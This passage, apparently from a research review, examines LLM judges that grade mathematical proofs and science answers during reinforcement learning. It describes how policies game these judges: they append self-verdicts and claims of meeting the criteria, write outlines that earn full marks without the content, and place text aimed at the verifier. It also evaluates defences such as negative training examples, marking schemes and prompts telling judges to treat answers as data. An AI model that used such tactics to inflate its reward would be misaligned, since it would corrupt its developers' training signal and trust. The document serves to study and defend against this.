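xVerify-3B also held up as the second judge in a training run. The gap between its reward and GPT-4o's score never exceeded 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy on AIME problems was still rising at step 550. Huang and colleagues recommend verdict-only judges for this reason. But the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge also returned a bare verdict when it accepted two thirds of the master keys. What xVerify-3B shares with the two robust models in the first table is that it combines a bare verdict with training on labelled examples, and the combination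 seems to matter more than leaving out the reasoning.

### A policy that learned to praise its own answers

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-verdicts took over a training run on long science answers. The judge, Qwen3-32B, checked each answer against a list of criteria, much as a proof judge uses a marking scheme. It returned true or false for each criterion, without an explanation.

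Before reinforcement learning, the policy had learned to imitate answers by a larger model that could see the grading criteria and had instructions to maximize the score. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, keyword matching flagged 75.2% of the policy's answers for mentioning the criteria or including claims about their own quality. The judge gave full marks to the policy's answer to a task that asked for a derivation in statistical physics. That answer described a complete derivation and included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the criteria. Another policy's answer, which included actual formulas, got 0.648 out of 1.

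The team then told the same judge not to give credit for such claims alone and had it regrade the flagged answers. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of its original score had come from answers whose claims were unsupported.

The second policy wrote its own answers and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each next token, instead of copying finished answers. Keyword matching flagged only 1.7% of its answers after the same number of reinforcement-learning steps. Wang and colleagues think the answers the first policy copied may have contained claims of compliance, which reinforcement learning then amplified. If so, developers should look for self-verdicts in their fine-tuning examples as well as in the policy's later output. Removing explicit instructions to maximize the score may not be enough. In a separate run, the larger model had no such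 instruction, and the policy still learned to write outlines that earned credit without the required content.

### Which defences researchers have tested

Format rules are the easiest defence to implement, and a minimum length would stop nearly every master key that a policy submits with no other text. The M3 and SU-01 teams adopted format filters but did not measure their effect. These rules can't catch a self-verdict at the end of a long, otherwise normal proof.

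Another option is to remove text that seems aimed at the grader, such as formatting markers or words that announce a verdict. Li, Wu and Liu estimated how much this could help by excluding all texts with such features from a test. Omni-Judge's acceptance rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but Qwen3 30B's fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because it also accepted ordinary phrases. Actually stripping special markers and tidying the spacing didn't help Qwen3 30B either. M3's grader goes further by rewriting the whole proof, though MiniMax published no test of that step.

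Training the judge on negative examples has the best evidence. Zhao and colleagues generated solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labelled it as a wrong response. These sentences typically restated the task without solving anything. The researchers added them to 160,000 existing labelled responses and fine-tuned a judge on the combined set. The judge accepted the ten master keys 0.1% of the time on average, although none of them had appeared among the added examples, and its agreement with human annotators stayed high.

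But most of that improvement came from the original 160,000 ordinary examples, which had already cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The negative examples helped more with the worst case, cutting it from 11.5% to 2.9%. The team tested the repaired judge only on fixed responses and did not report training a policy against it.

Li, Wu and Liu ran that kind of test on short-answer mathematics. They trained policies against Qwen3 30B as the judge and gave them no misleading texts to copy. With the original judge, five of ten runs on one mathematics set and three of ten on another collapsed into producing answers that the judge wrongly accepted. After they fine-tuned the judge on negative examples, none of the ten runs on either set collapsed.

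No list of misleading texts is complete, so a judge also has to reject texts it never saw in training. Varied negative examples seem to help. Training Omni-Judge on a set balanced across nine kinds of text cut its acceptance of unfamiliar texts from about 30% to 10%. Training it on a random sample from the same collection left the rate at about 32%, although the judge learned to reject almost all texts like those in the sample.

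Prompts that warn the judge are easy to add, but results have been mixed. The instruction to reject unclear or incomplete solutions did not protect the judges in the master-key tests. The more specific warning in the science experiment worked much better on answers the policy had already written, but it is unclear whether it would still work if the policy trained against it. It is also unknown how often the warning makes the judge reject correct answers, because the team regraded only flagged answers.

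Wang and colleagues used a stricter procedure for their final evaluation. The judge, GPT-4o mini, had to quote the passage that satisfied each content-based criterion, and the team checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. This makes it harder to credit missing content, but a proof grader would still have to decide whether the quoted step is valid.

### An anti-instruction prompt in proof training

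Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, adopted a warning of this kind for actual proofs. They trained Intern-S2-Preview-35B to study mathematics textbooks and prove exercises from them. The judge, GLM-5.2, received the problem, a reference solution and the policy's final proof, but not its hidden reasoning, so the policy had one fewer place to put persuasive text.

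The grading prompt requires the judge to treat everything in the problem and the proof as material to evaluate, never as instructions. The judge must ignore attempts to redefine correctness, relax the standard of rigour or excuse missing steps, and disregard language aimed at the verifier unless it also adds real mathematical justification. It also must not accept a step merely because the proof cites a famous theorem or calls the claim well known. This rule addresses the kind of skipped argument that spread through the M2 run. The grader accepted a proof only if eight independent reviews all found no error.

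Measured accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5% over 50 steps of training. This is weak evidence that the prompt worked, because GLM-5.2 supplied both the reward and the accuracy figures, so any text that fooled it would have raised both. Kong and colleagues did not test the prompt without the warning, so we can't separate the warning's effect from those of the reference solution and the eight reviews. The warning is worth using because it is easy to include, but it isn't a proven defence.

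### How far the short-answer results carry over to proofs

Master keys sent alone are probably a minor threat to proof graders, because a one-line response is easy to filter out and a proof grader is supposed to assess an argument, not just match a final answer. Still, there is no obvious reason proof graders would be free of odd weaknesses that accuracy tests miss.

Self-verdicts are a more serious concern because they fit naturally into a long proof. Mathematicians often end an argument by stating that the claim now follows, so a filter can't simply ban such sentences. Self-verdicts would also fit in the "Verification" sections that spread through the M2 policy's proofs. The science experiment is the closest match to this setting, since its answers were long and its judge used a list of criteria.

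The risk from embedded instructions is harder to assess, because their acceptance rates come from texts that researchers wrote, and none of the training runs described so far is documented as having produced them. Training can only reinforce what a policy happens to write, and a maths model would rarely address its grader. It could do so more often if its training data contains grading prompts or discussions of how to influence a judge.

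Two of the defences that worked best on short answers don't transfer well to proofs. One is leaving the problem out of the grader's prompt, but a proof grader needs the problem to check that the proof establishes the right result. The other is having the grader return only a verdict, which would probably make it miss errors that take several steps of reasoning to find. Negative examples should transfer more easily, but they would need to be long, plausible proofs that replace the key argument with a statement that the proof is correct, because training a grader only to reject stray punctuation teaches it little about proofs.

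## Do reference solutions and marking schemes make a grader more reliable?

A grader that sees only the problem and the proof has to work out what a correct solution needs, and on a hard problem it may fail. Developers can help by adding a reference solution, a marking scheme or both. On proofs that experts have marked, a marking scheme usually brings the grader's scores closer to the experts', while a reference solution adds little once the grader has a scheme. There is much less evidence on whether either one makes a grader harder to exploit during training.

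### What a marking scheme contains

Qu and colleagues published some of the marking schemes from the QED-Nano project. One is for a problem that asks for a proof that a sequence eventually cycles. The sequence starts at 1 and follows the rule a₍ₙ₊₁₎ = d(aₙ) + c, where d(m) is the number of divisors of m and c is a fixed positive integer.

A number m has at most m/2 + 1 divisors, because every divisor other than m itself is at most m/2. Any large term is therefore followed by a smaller one, so the sequence is bounded. A bounded sequence of positive integers must repeat a value, and because each term determines the next, the sequence cycles from then on. The marking scheme divides this argument into 7 points.

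| Checkpoint | Points |
|---|---|
| State or prove a suitable bound on the number of divisors | 1 |
| Combine the bound with the rule to show that large terms shrink | 2 |
| Conclude that the sequence is bounded | 2 |
| Show that some value must repeat | 1 |
| Explain why a repeated value leads to a cycle | 1 |

Two further lists, of zero-credit items and deductions, limit a proof's score. The zero-credit items include proving the result only for particular values of c, and calling the sequence periodic because it is bounded without proving that it is bounded. The deductions include one point for relying on the false claim that d(n) is never more than √n, and a cap of 5 points for a proof that establishes the bound but never explains why a value must repeat. The first three checkpoints already add up to 5, so the cap guards against a judge that awards the last two points anyway.

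Some problems have several standard solutions. The marking schemes for these problems list a separate chain of checkpoints for each solution, and the judge takes the highest total without adding points across chains.

### How developers produce the schemes

Experienced markers can write marking schemes by hand, but training requires thousands of schemes. Ma and colleagues therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a scheme from each problem and its official solution. They instructed the model to allot at least 4 points to the main idea and at most 3 to routine work. Qu and colleagues adapted this method, using Gemini 3 Pro to write schemes for about 5,000 training problems.

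Generated marking schemes are good but uneven. When two experts rated 36 of them from 0 to 3, both gave 35 a 2 or a 3. In Ma and colleagues' final dataset, experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Their most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma, definition or formula. During training, a policy could exploit such a scheme by listing relevant theorems. The experts also found that partial credit tended to follow the steps of the official solution. For one olympiad problem, the human-written scheme gave credit for proofs of weaker bounds, while the generated one gave credit only for progress along the official route.

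A generated marking scheme can also repeat errors in the official solution, because the model that writes the scheme is told to treat that solution as correct. This is reasonable for solutions published by a competition, but Qu and colleagues took some of theirs from an online forum. They used GPT-5-Nano to discard solutions that had major gaps or that other forum users disputed, but a small model will probably miss some of these.

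Human revision can improve a scheme, but the judge still has to apply it correctly. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems. GPT-5.2 Pro drafted the marking schemes, Gemini 3.0 Pro checked them, and experts revised them to match their own standards. Several judges still graded too generously. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5's scores exceeded the experts' average by up to 0.18 and Llama 4 Maverick's by up to 0.36 (about 1.3 and 2.5 points out of 7). Every judge had a scheme, so these results don't show how much the schemes helped.

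### The ProofBench experiments

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of schemes and references on ProofBench, a dataset they built from 145 problems set in six competitions. SU-01's results use a different, two-part benchmark with a similar name. Three models, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, each wrote one proof per problem, and three experts scored the resulting 435 proofs from 0 to 7. The experts used the schemes as guidance, not as strict checklists. Two or more experts scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores were within one point 87.5% of the time. The experts could also consult an AI-generated judgment, which may have moved some of their scores closer to those of the models.

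The team then gave six judges different combinations of materials. The table shows how far, on average, each judge's scores were from the experts' scores, in points out of 7.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
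| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

A marking scheme alone reduced every judge's error by at least 0.6 points. A reference solution alone also helped every judge, but less, probably because it shows what a complete proof looks like but not how many points to give an incomplete one.

Much of the improvement came from the judges giving fewer undeserved points. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 scored proofs 0.92 points too high on average, and it scored weak proofs, those with expert scores of 0 to 2, about 1.7 points too high. One proof of a problem from the 2022 Putnam competition relied on an inequality that fails for some of the numbers involved. Without the two documents, o3 marked the proof as essentially correct and gave it 7 points, but with both it found the flaw and gave the proof 1 point.

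The best design, ProofGrader, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme and takes the median score from five runs. Its average error was 0.926, compared with 0.98 for single runs and 1.68 for o3 originally, so most of the improvement came from the documents and instructions.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether the grader could pick out good proofs. They had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. The proofs ProofGrader chose averaged 4.14 points from the experts, compared with 2.48 for those chosen by a binary judge, which could only call a proof correct or incorrect. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62, so ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the binary judge and the best possible choices.

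This comparison changes several things at once. ProofGrader had a scheme, a finer scale and five runs, while the binary judge had no scheme and couldn't rank the proofs it accepted. NVIDIA's *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* repeated the test on the same 29 problems with other judges, averaging 32 judgments per proof. The finer scale had no consistent advantage in finding a correct proof, and adding a reference or a scheme didn't help. This is probably because an average of 32 yes-or-no verdicts is already a fine-grained score, which let the binary judge catch up. Only 14 of the 29 problems had a correct proof among the 16 candidates, so this test can't detect small differences.

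### What the reference adds to the scheme

In the ProofBench table, five of the six judges did better with the marking scheme alone than with both the scheme and the reference solution. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scheme-only prompt required the judge to follow the scheme exactly, while the prompt for both documents let the judge use it flexibly. Ma and colleagues also gave three judges both documents with a strict prompt, which allows a closer comparison.

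| Judge | Scheme only, strict | Both, strict | Both, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.37 |

With strict instructions, adding the reference to the marking scheme slightly raised the error of all three judges. These differences are smaller than the margins of uncertainty, so they don't show that references do harm. But they suggest that o3's better result with both documents came from the flexible instructions, not the reference. Testing o3 with the scheme alone and flexible instructions would help settle this, but Ma and colleagues don't report such a test. In their later conference poster, they describe references as helping "selectively".

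Qu and colleagues found a similar pattern when choosing a grader for QED-Nano. They had two Qwen models write solutions to 60 training problems, then compared judges given the marking scheme alone with judges also given a reference solution. Adding the reference raised the error of their chosen judge, GPT-OSS-20B with medium reasoning effort, from 1.19 to 1.26. The error rose from 1.17 to 1.19 with high effort, and from 1.16 to 1.24 for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. The team left the reference out of the final grader.

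Their test differs from Ma and colleagues' in two ways. It used Gemini 3 Pro's scores, rather than experts' scores, as the standard of truth, and Gemini 3 Pro had also written the marking schemes. The test may therefore have favoured judges that stayed close to those schemes.

They also measured error differently. Before comparing scores, Qu and colleagues subtracted each grader's average for the problem, as GRPO does when it computes advantages. Suppose the correct scores for four proofs are 5, 1, 1 and 1, and a judge gives 7, 3, 3 and 3. The average error would be 2 by Ma and colleagues' measure but zero by Qu and colleagues' measure, because both sets of scores put the first proof 4 points above the others. If a reference mainly helps by lowering a judge's scores for all proofs equally, the QED-Nano test can't detect that benefit. The benefit would also matter little for GRPO, because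 a constant shift in scores doesn't change the advantages.

A reference solution seems to help most when it is used to write the marking scheme. Also showing it to the grader makes the input longer and has little measured benefit.

### Why NVIDIA's study found no significant gain

The NVIDIA study concluded that adding a reference solution or marking scheme did not significantly improve a judge's verdicts on proofs. In its main tests, the judge gave a yes-or-no verdict on each proof, decided by majority vote over five runs. One test set had 204 proofs, mostly from MathArena, a project that collects human-graded solutions to recent contests. Another had 429 proofs from ProofBench, which were treated as correct if experts had given them at least 6 points.

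The study's detailed results are more favourable to marking schemes than its conclusion suggests. Its precision, recall and accuracy figures for the ProofBench proofs imply the following approximate error rates.

| Judge | False acceptance, without scheme | False acceptance, with scheme | False rejection, without scheme | False rejection, with scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 40% | 15% | 9% | 15% |
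| GPT-OSS-120B | 8% | 6% | 21% | 20% |

For the weaker judge, the scheme removed more than half of the false acceptances but added some false rejections. That is a large improvement for a grader meant to supply rewards. On the MathArena set, however, the scheme made almost no difference. It reduced Qwen's false acceptances by about 8% and increased GPT-OSS-120B's by about 9%, and both judges still accepted nearly every correct proof.

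A marking scheme is especially useful for deciding how much an incomplete proof is worth, which a judge that only accepts or rejects doesn't need to do. But the yes-or-no format can't explain the weak result by itself, because the scheme helped Qwen a great deal on ProofBench proofs, where the verdicts were also yes or no. The strength of the judge probably matters, since GPT-OSS-120B made fewer false acceptances to begin with and had less to gain, but that doesn't explain why the same Qwen model improved on one set and hardly at all on the other.

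A marking scheme also helps more when it matches the one the experts used. When Ma and colleagues replaced the experts' schemes with new ones from the same model and prompt, o3's error rose from 0.96 to 1.16. With only a reference it was 1.33, so the new schemes lost about half of the added benefit. This suggests that schemes help in these tests partly by telling the judge which conventions the experts followed. That can't explain NVIDIA's mixed results, because both test sets came with the human graders' own schemes. The difference may come from the proofs. NVIDIA describes the MathArena set as harder, with few correct proofs, and its wrong proofs may contain errors that a list of checkpoints doesn't help a judge find.

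NVIDIA also trained Qwen to judge proofs, with and without schemes. On the MathArena set, the best version was trained without schemes but given them during the test. Its precision was 60%, compared with 40% for a version given schemes in both training and testing. One possible reason is that a judge trained with schemes can learn to compare proofs with them instead of learning to check the mathematics. But this explanation is uncertain, because the version trained with schemes had the better balance of precision and recall on the ProofBench proofs.

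### Anchoring on the reference

A judge given a reference solution or marking scheme may grade a proof by how closely it resembles them instead of whether it is correct. This is called anchoring, and it can cause both false rejections and false acceptances.

The clearest evidence that a wrong reference solution can mislead a grader comes from physics marking. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports an experiment that gave five models false reference solutions. Every model became less accurate on structured questions. In the most extreme cases, all five gave zero to a fully correct answer because it disagreed with the reference. A proof grader could fail in the same way if its reference contains a mistake.

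Even a correct reference can lead a judge to misgrade a proof that uses a different method. In their flexible prompt, Ma and colleagues tell the judge to put mathematical validity above the marking scheme. If a proof uses a different valid method, the judge should "map its steps to equivalent rubric checkpoints", award the corresponding points, and not deduct points for missing steps that the method doesn't need. The rule is sensible, but a judge must understand an unfamiliar argument to apply it.

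Weaker judges seem to grade less accurately when given this freedom. On ProofBench, the flexible prompt was best for o3, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had lower errors with the strict one. Qu and colleagues found the same with GPT-OSS-20B when they tested five prompts on 438 human-graded solutions to 22 MathArena problems. The strict prompt had an error of 1.21, compared with 1.43 for the flexible one and 1.57 for the worst. Training usually requires a judge that is cheap to run, so developers will often prefer the strict prompt.

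Qu and colleagues' strict prompt keeps the rule about alternative methods but also instructs the judge to automatically penalize any proof that omits a step in the marking scheme. These instructions conflict when a valid proof doesn't need that step. If the judge applies the penalty anyway, correct but unusual proofs lose reward, and the policy could learn to imitate the official solution.

One remedy is to give the judge a reference that uses the same method as the proof. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia et al., 2025) collected many solutions to each problem and had a model group them by approach. For each new proof, the model finds the closest group, breaks that solution into its main ideas, writes a 7-point scheme and then grades. The paper reports that this agreed better with human scores than a judge without references, which tended to be too generous to incomplete proofs. The method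 still needs a published solution that takes the same approach. It also treats any contradiction with the reference as an error in the proof, so it too could reject correct work if the reference is wrong.

False acceptances are the greater concern for training. Ma and colleagues examined 50 of ProofGrader's large errors and found that it sometimes gave high scores to proofs that had the same structure as the marking scheme but a false central claim. One such proof, which o3 wrote for a 2025 Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad problem, performed several correct manipulations but rewrote a key condition incorrectly. When ProofGrader scored a proof too low, it had typically penalized an abandoned false start, counted one flaw twice or demanded proof of trivial steps. Rejecting a different method was not among the common reasons. A strong judge with flexible instructions may therefore be less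 likely to penalize alternative methods unfairly than to give undeserved credit to proofs that resemble the scheme.

In an especially clear false acceptance from the NVIDIA study, GPT-5 accepted an invalid proof by GPT-OSS and gave as one of its reasons that the conclusion matched the known answer. The problem was to find all positive integers k for which the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients C(n,0) to C(n,n) is divisible by n + 1 for every positive n. The answer is all even k. GPT-OSS correctly showed that odd k fail, then offered a counting argument for even k. That argument never uses the fact that k is even, so it would also "prove" that odd k work, contradicting the first half of the proof.

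GPT-5 accepted 7 of 48 incorrect proofs of two hard olympiad problems. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote over five judgments fixed this.

### Agreement with experts and resistance to training

Most of these experiments measure how well a grader agrees with experts on existing proofs. Ma and colleagues did not train a policy with ProofGrader. Their best-of-16 test comes closer to training because it favors proofs that the grader overrates, but the model writing the proofs never changes in response. None of these studies ran the more direct test, which would train the same policy with and without a marking scheme, keep the judge fixed, and have experts mark proofs from throughout both runs.

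Agreement on a fixed set can also come from superficial patterns. The NVIDIA team wrote a simple rule for a public collection of graded proofs. It accepted a proof only if the proof contained three hyphens in a row and the problem did not contain the word "triangle". This rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. Models often fail at geometry, and the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs often separated sections with hyphens. A policy could easily learn to add hyphens, so a judge that relied on them would soon lose its accuracy during training.

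A grader's error also depends on which model writes the proofs. On 36 problems, ProofGrader's average error was only 0.43 for proofs by two small models, less than half its error on ProofBench. About 70% of those proofs deserved zero, which made them easy to grade. A weak policy's proofs may therefore be easy to grade at first and become harder as it learns to write plausible partial proofs. A test on its early proofs would then overstate how reliable the grader will be later. Even on the small models' proofs, the reference solution and marking scheme mattered a great deal. A single o3 run had an error of 0.49 with both and 1.76 with neither.

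The M2 run shows that a marking scheme alone does not prevent exploitation. Its single judge had one, and the policy still learned to produce long, neatly structured proofs that skipped the hard step. Although a policy never sees the scheme, it can learn from rewards which statements tend to earn points. ProofGrader overrates proofs that mirror the scheme, which suggests that a stronger judge could be exploited in the same way.

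## What does a model learn when partial credit is the reward?

A marking scheme lets a grader score unfinished proofs, and a policy that is still learning writes mostly unfinished proofs. Suppose four attempts at a hard problem earn 0, 0, 1 and 3 points out of 7. GRPO compares each score with the mean, which is 1, so it makes the fourth attempt more likely and the first two less likely. If only complete proofs earned a reward, all four attempts would get zero and the policy would learn nothing from them.

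However, GRPO makes the same update whether the fourth attempt proved enough to deserve its 3 points or only claimed to. With partial credit, a policy can learn to write text that looks like progress long before it can write a complete proof.

### How much signal partial credit adds

In an extreme case, reported in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a pass/fail reward gave credit to only 21 of 6,000 responses. The responses came in groups of six, so at least 979 of the 1,000 groups gave the policy nothing to learn from, even though some of the failed responses met about 90% of the criteria by weight. Graded rewards gave a non-zero score to 62.2% of responses.

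Developers of proof models can avoid much of this by choosing training problems of suitable difficulty. For QED-Nano, Qu and colleagues had the untrained model attempt each problem 128 times, then dropped the problems that were very easy for it or that it never solved. In training, the model made 16 attempts per problem and failed all of them on only 2% to 3% of the remaining problems.

Partial credit is safest when an exact check awards it. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, the policy learned more when it was rewarded for both each valid step and the whole proof than when it received either reward alone. Lean verified the steps, so the policy couldn't earn credit for a step just by asserting it, whereas a language-model judge might accept an invalid step.

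### When accurate partial credit still holds a policy back

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) shows that partial credit can slow learning even if the grader makes no mistakes. In the paper's simplified model, training pushes each kind of response up or down in proportion to its probability times its advantage, so common responses get a stronger push than rare ones.

Suppose a policy writes complete proofs, worth 7 points, in 1% of its attempts, 3-point proofs in 30%, and proofs that score 0 in the rest. The mean score is 0.97, so a complete proof is 6.03 points above the mean and a 3-point proof is 2.03 above it. But the 3-point proofs are 30 times as common, so training reinforces them about ten times as strongly overall. The policy may then settle on 3-point proofs, which delays its learning to write complete ones. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can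 be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough.

They also trained a small Qwen model with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, but it learned both when it was rewarded only for following both. When the two were about equally hard, either reward worked. There were exceptions, including cases where half credit taught both instructions and the stricter reward failed.

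This problem may be less severe for proofs than for unrelated instructions. In the theory, the delay need not occur if the partial answer and the best answer are similar enough that learning one helps with the other. Practising a correctly proved lemma is useful because the lemma is often part of the full proof, but practising a dead end that happens to earn 3 points is not.

### How graders try to stop unearned points

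QED-Nano's grading prompt allows credit for intermediate claims only when the proof justifies them, not when they are "merely asserted." The judge should give conservative partial credit for steps that are plausible but poorly justified. The marking schemes add zero-credit items and caps for particular problems, but the published examples show how hard these are to get right.

One grading scheme is for a geometry problem whose official solution has two parts. The first part, worth 4 points, proves that two points are "isogonal conjugates", which means that the lines joining them to each corner of the triangle are mirror images in that corner's angle bisector. The second part, worth 3 points, finishes the proof with a standard theorem. Claiming the relationship without proof earns nothing by itself, but a proof that assumes it and applies the theorem correctly can still get the 3 points. A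 policy could therefore collect almost half the points while skipping the main argument. If every other attempt scored zero, dividing by the spread of scores would give this attempt the same advantage a complete proof would get in its place.

Another scheme is for a problem about counting pairs of grid paths that never meet. A response with only the line 70² − 210 × 15 = 1750 would earn 4 points for the right numbers and arguably 2 more for setting up the standard method, and it would lose only 1 point for giving no justification. The general prompt should prevent such a high score, but only if the judge follows it over the more specific scheme. The scheme also has a better rule, which gives a point for counting all pairs of paths only if the solution makes some progress on the pairs that meet.

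Lists of criteria have a known weakness: they can give credit for a later step when an earlier one is missing. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this "false credit propagation" and describes a remedy that records which criteria depend on which others. Capping the scores of flawed solutions is simpler, but it helps only if the cap is low enough. The grader in *RetroChessBench* (2026), which covers puzzles about the history of chess positions, limits any solution with a fatal error to 0.90 out of 1. This keeps complete solutions ranked highest, but if no attempt in a group is complete, a fatally flawed one with 0.90 gets far more reinforcement than an honest one with 0.30.

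*RetroChessBench* also requires the judge to quote evidence for the credit it gives. Wang and colleagues used a similar rule when they regraded the science answers full of self-verdicts. The average score fell by 0.43 points, but discarding credit for missing or empty quotations accounted for only about 0.02 of that. Most of the fall came from the judge's closer reading, and it is unclear how much of this was due to the warning and how much to having to find a quotation.

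Their experiment also shows that exploitation can destroy the signal that partial credit is supposed to provide. By step 600, all eight answers had full marks in 41.2% of the groups, so the scores no longer distinguished those answers. In the run that produced outlines, the policy scored just as well by writing instructions for an answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote lines such as "Provide a quantitative example" and got full marks. After a check for actual content, that run's average fell from 0.677 to 0.362. The equivalent in a proof would be a plan to show that a sequence is bounded and then find a repeated value, with neither step carried out.

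### What QED-Nano gained

QED-Nano started as a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Qu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained it by reinforcement learning on about 5,000 problems, where GPT-OSS-20B graded its proofs against the generated marking schemes. The model worked in rounds, reasoning, summarizing its progress and continuing from the summary, so it could practise long arguments without producing a single very long response.

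In the table, IMO-ProofBench is the two-part benchmark used for SU-01, and ProofBench is the set Ma and colleagues built. Gemini 3 Pro graded the results. The last row adds a search procedure that generates many solutions and combines them.

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | Final answers (IMO-AnswerBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20.4% | 19.5% | 55.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 33.3% | 57.5% |
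| After reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 44.9% | 67.5% |
| With search | 56.9% | 62.6% | 76.5% |

Reinforcement learning raised the ProofBench score by 11.6 points but the IMO-ProofBench score by only 0.5, which is well within the variation between runs. One possible reason is that ProofBench resembles the training reward. Qu and colleagues created their marking schemes by adapting the method used for ProofBench's, and the training judge's prompt has the same origin. The policy may partly have learned to write proofs that suit this style of marking.

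That can't be the whole explanation, because the score on final answers also rose by 10 points. The policy had no training on answer-only questions, and a neater layout wouldn't correct a wrong answer. Some of the gain may also come from learning to finish within the length limit. After fine-tuning, the model tended to ramble, and early in reinforcement learning about 60% of its attempts hit that limit.

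Qu and colleagues don't report training the same model with a reward only for complete proofs, so we can't tell how much partial credit contributed. SU-01, a larger model, improved without partial credit, using a pass/fail proof reward.

### What a human reader found in QED-Nano's proofs

An evaluator read QED-Nano's solutions to 14 problems, eight from IMO-ProofBench and six from the 2025 IMO, and found no clear evidence of reward hacking.

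When the evaluator disagreed with Gemini 3 Pro's score, the score was usually too high. For the model without search, the evaluator's notes call the automated score or the marking scheme too lenient on six of the 14 problems. Most differences were small. On a polynomial problem, for instance, Gemini gave 6 points to a proof that missed valid solutions, and the evaluator gave it 4.

A small difference can still matter in training. The last problem of the 2025 IMO asks for the fewest tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving one empty square in each row and column. The generated grading scheme gave a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, which the evaluator considered far too trivial for credit. If only some attempts include the restatement, the policy learns to include it.

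Gemini and the evaluator disagreed substantially only on the computation-heavy solution with an algebraic error, which QED-Nano wrote with search for a 2025 IMO geometry problem. Gemini gave it the full 7 points and the evaluator gave it 0, partly because it also skipped major calculations. The team did not regard this as deliberate reward hacking, since other models had tried similar approaches. The inspection can't show whether reinforcement learning made such solutions more common, because it compared the finished model with the original Qwen model and not with the fine-tuned model from which reinforcement learning began.

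Long calculations also made the inspection less reliable. For another geometry proof, the evaluator wrote, "I will simply trust the LLM judge that it is correct," so the proof's score of 7 is not an independent check. QED-Nano strongly tends to use calculation in geometry, so its geometry proofs are both the hardest to check and the most likely to contain a hidden algebraic mistake.

### Judge failures and rubric failures

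*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured exploitation throughout training, in medicine and science rather than mathematics. Each question had a weighted list of criteria, called a rubric, and a judge decided which criteria an answer met. The paper distinguishes two ways a score can mislead. In a judge failure, the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. In a rubric failure, the judge applies the criteria correctly, but the rubric leaves out something important.

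To detect judge failures, they had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regrade the answers every 25 steps. They then looked at the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three models rejected. If ten equally weighted criteria are newly credited and the three models unanimously reject four, the rate is 40%.

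| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept climbing after the panel's score had levelled off. Scores on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, confirmed that the answers were getting worse. They peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the policy kept its HealthBench gains to the end. Exploitation grew the same way in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters as in the main 7-billion-parameter policy, so a more capable policy didn't solve the problem.

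Part of the exploitation rate is random judging error, because criteria that the judge credits inconsistently also count as newly credited. The rate can also rise because genuine progress has slowed. The divergence between the reward and the panel's score is stronger evidence of reward hacking, since random error would not explain it.

GPT-OSS-20B, the judge used for QED-Nano, did fairly well in this study. On answers from the untrained policy, it wrongly credited 5.0% of all criteria in medicine and 5.7% in science, close to the rates for the larger GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% and 19.8%. This is mildly reassuring about QED-Nano, but recognizing that an answer mentions a symptom is much easier than recognizing that a lemma has a valid proof.

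Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36.0%, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 34.6%, the judge filled in something the answer left unstated. In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or general relevance in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

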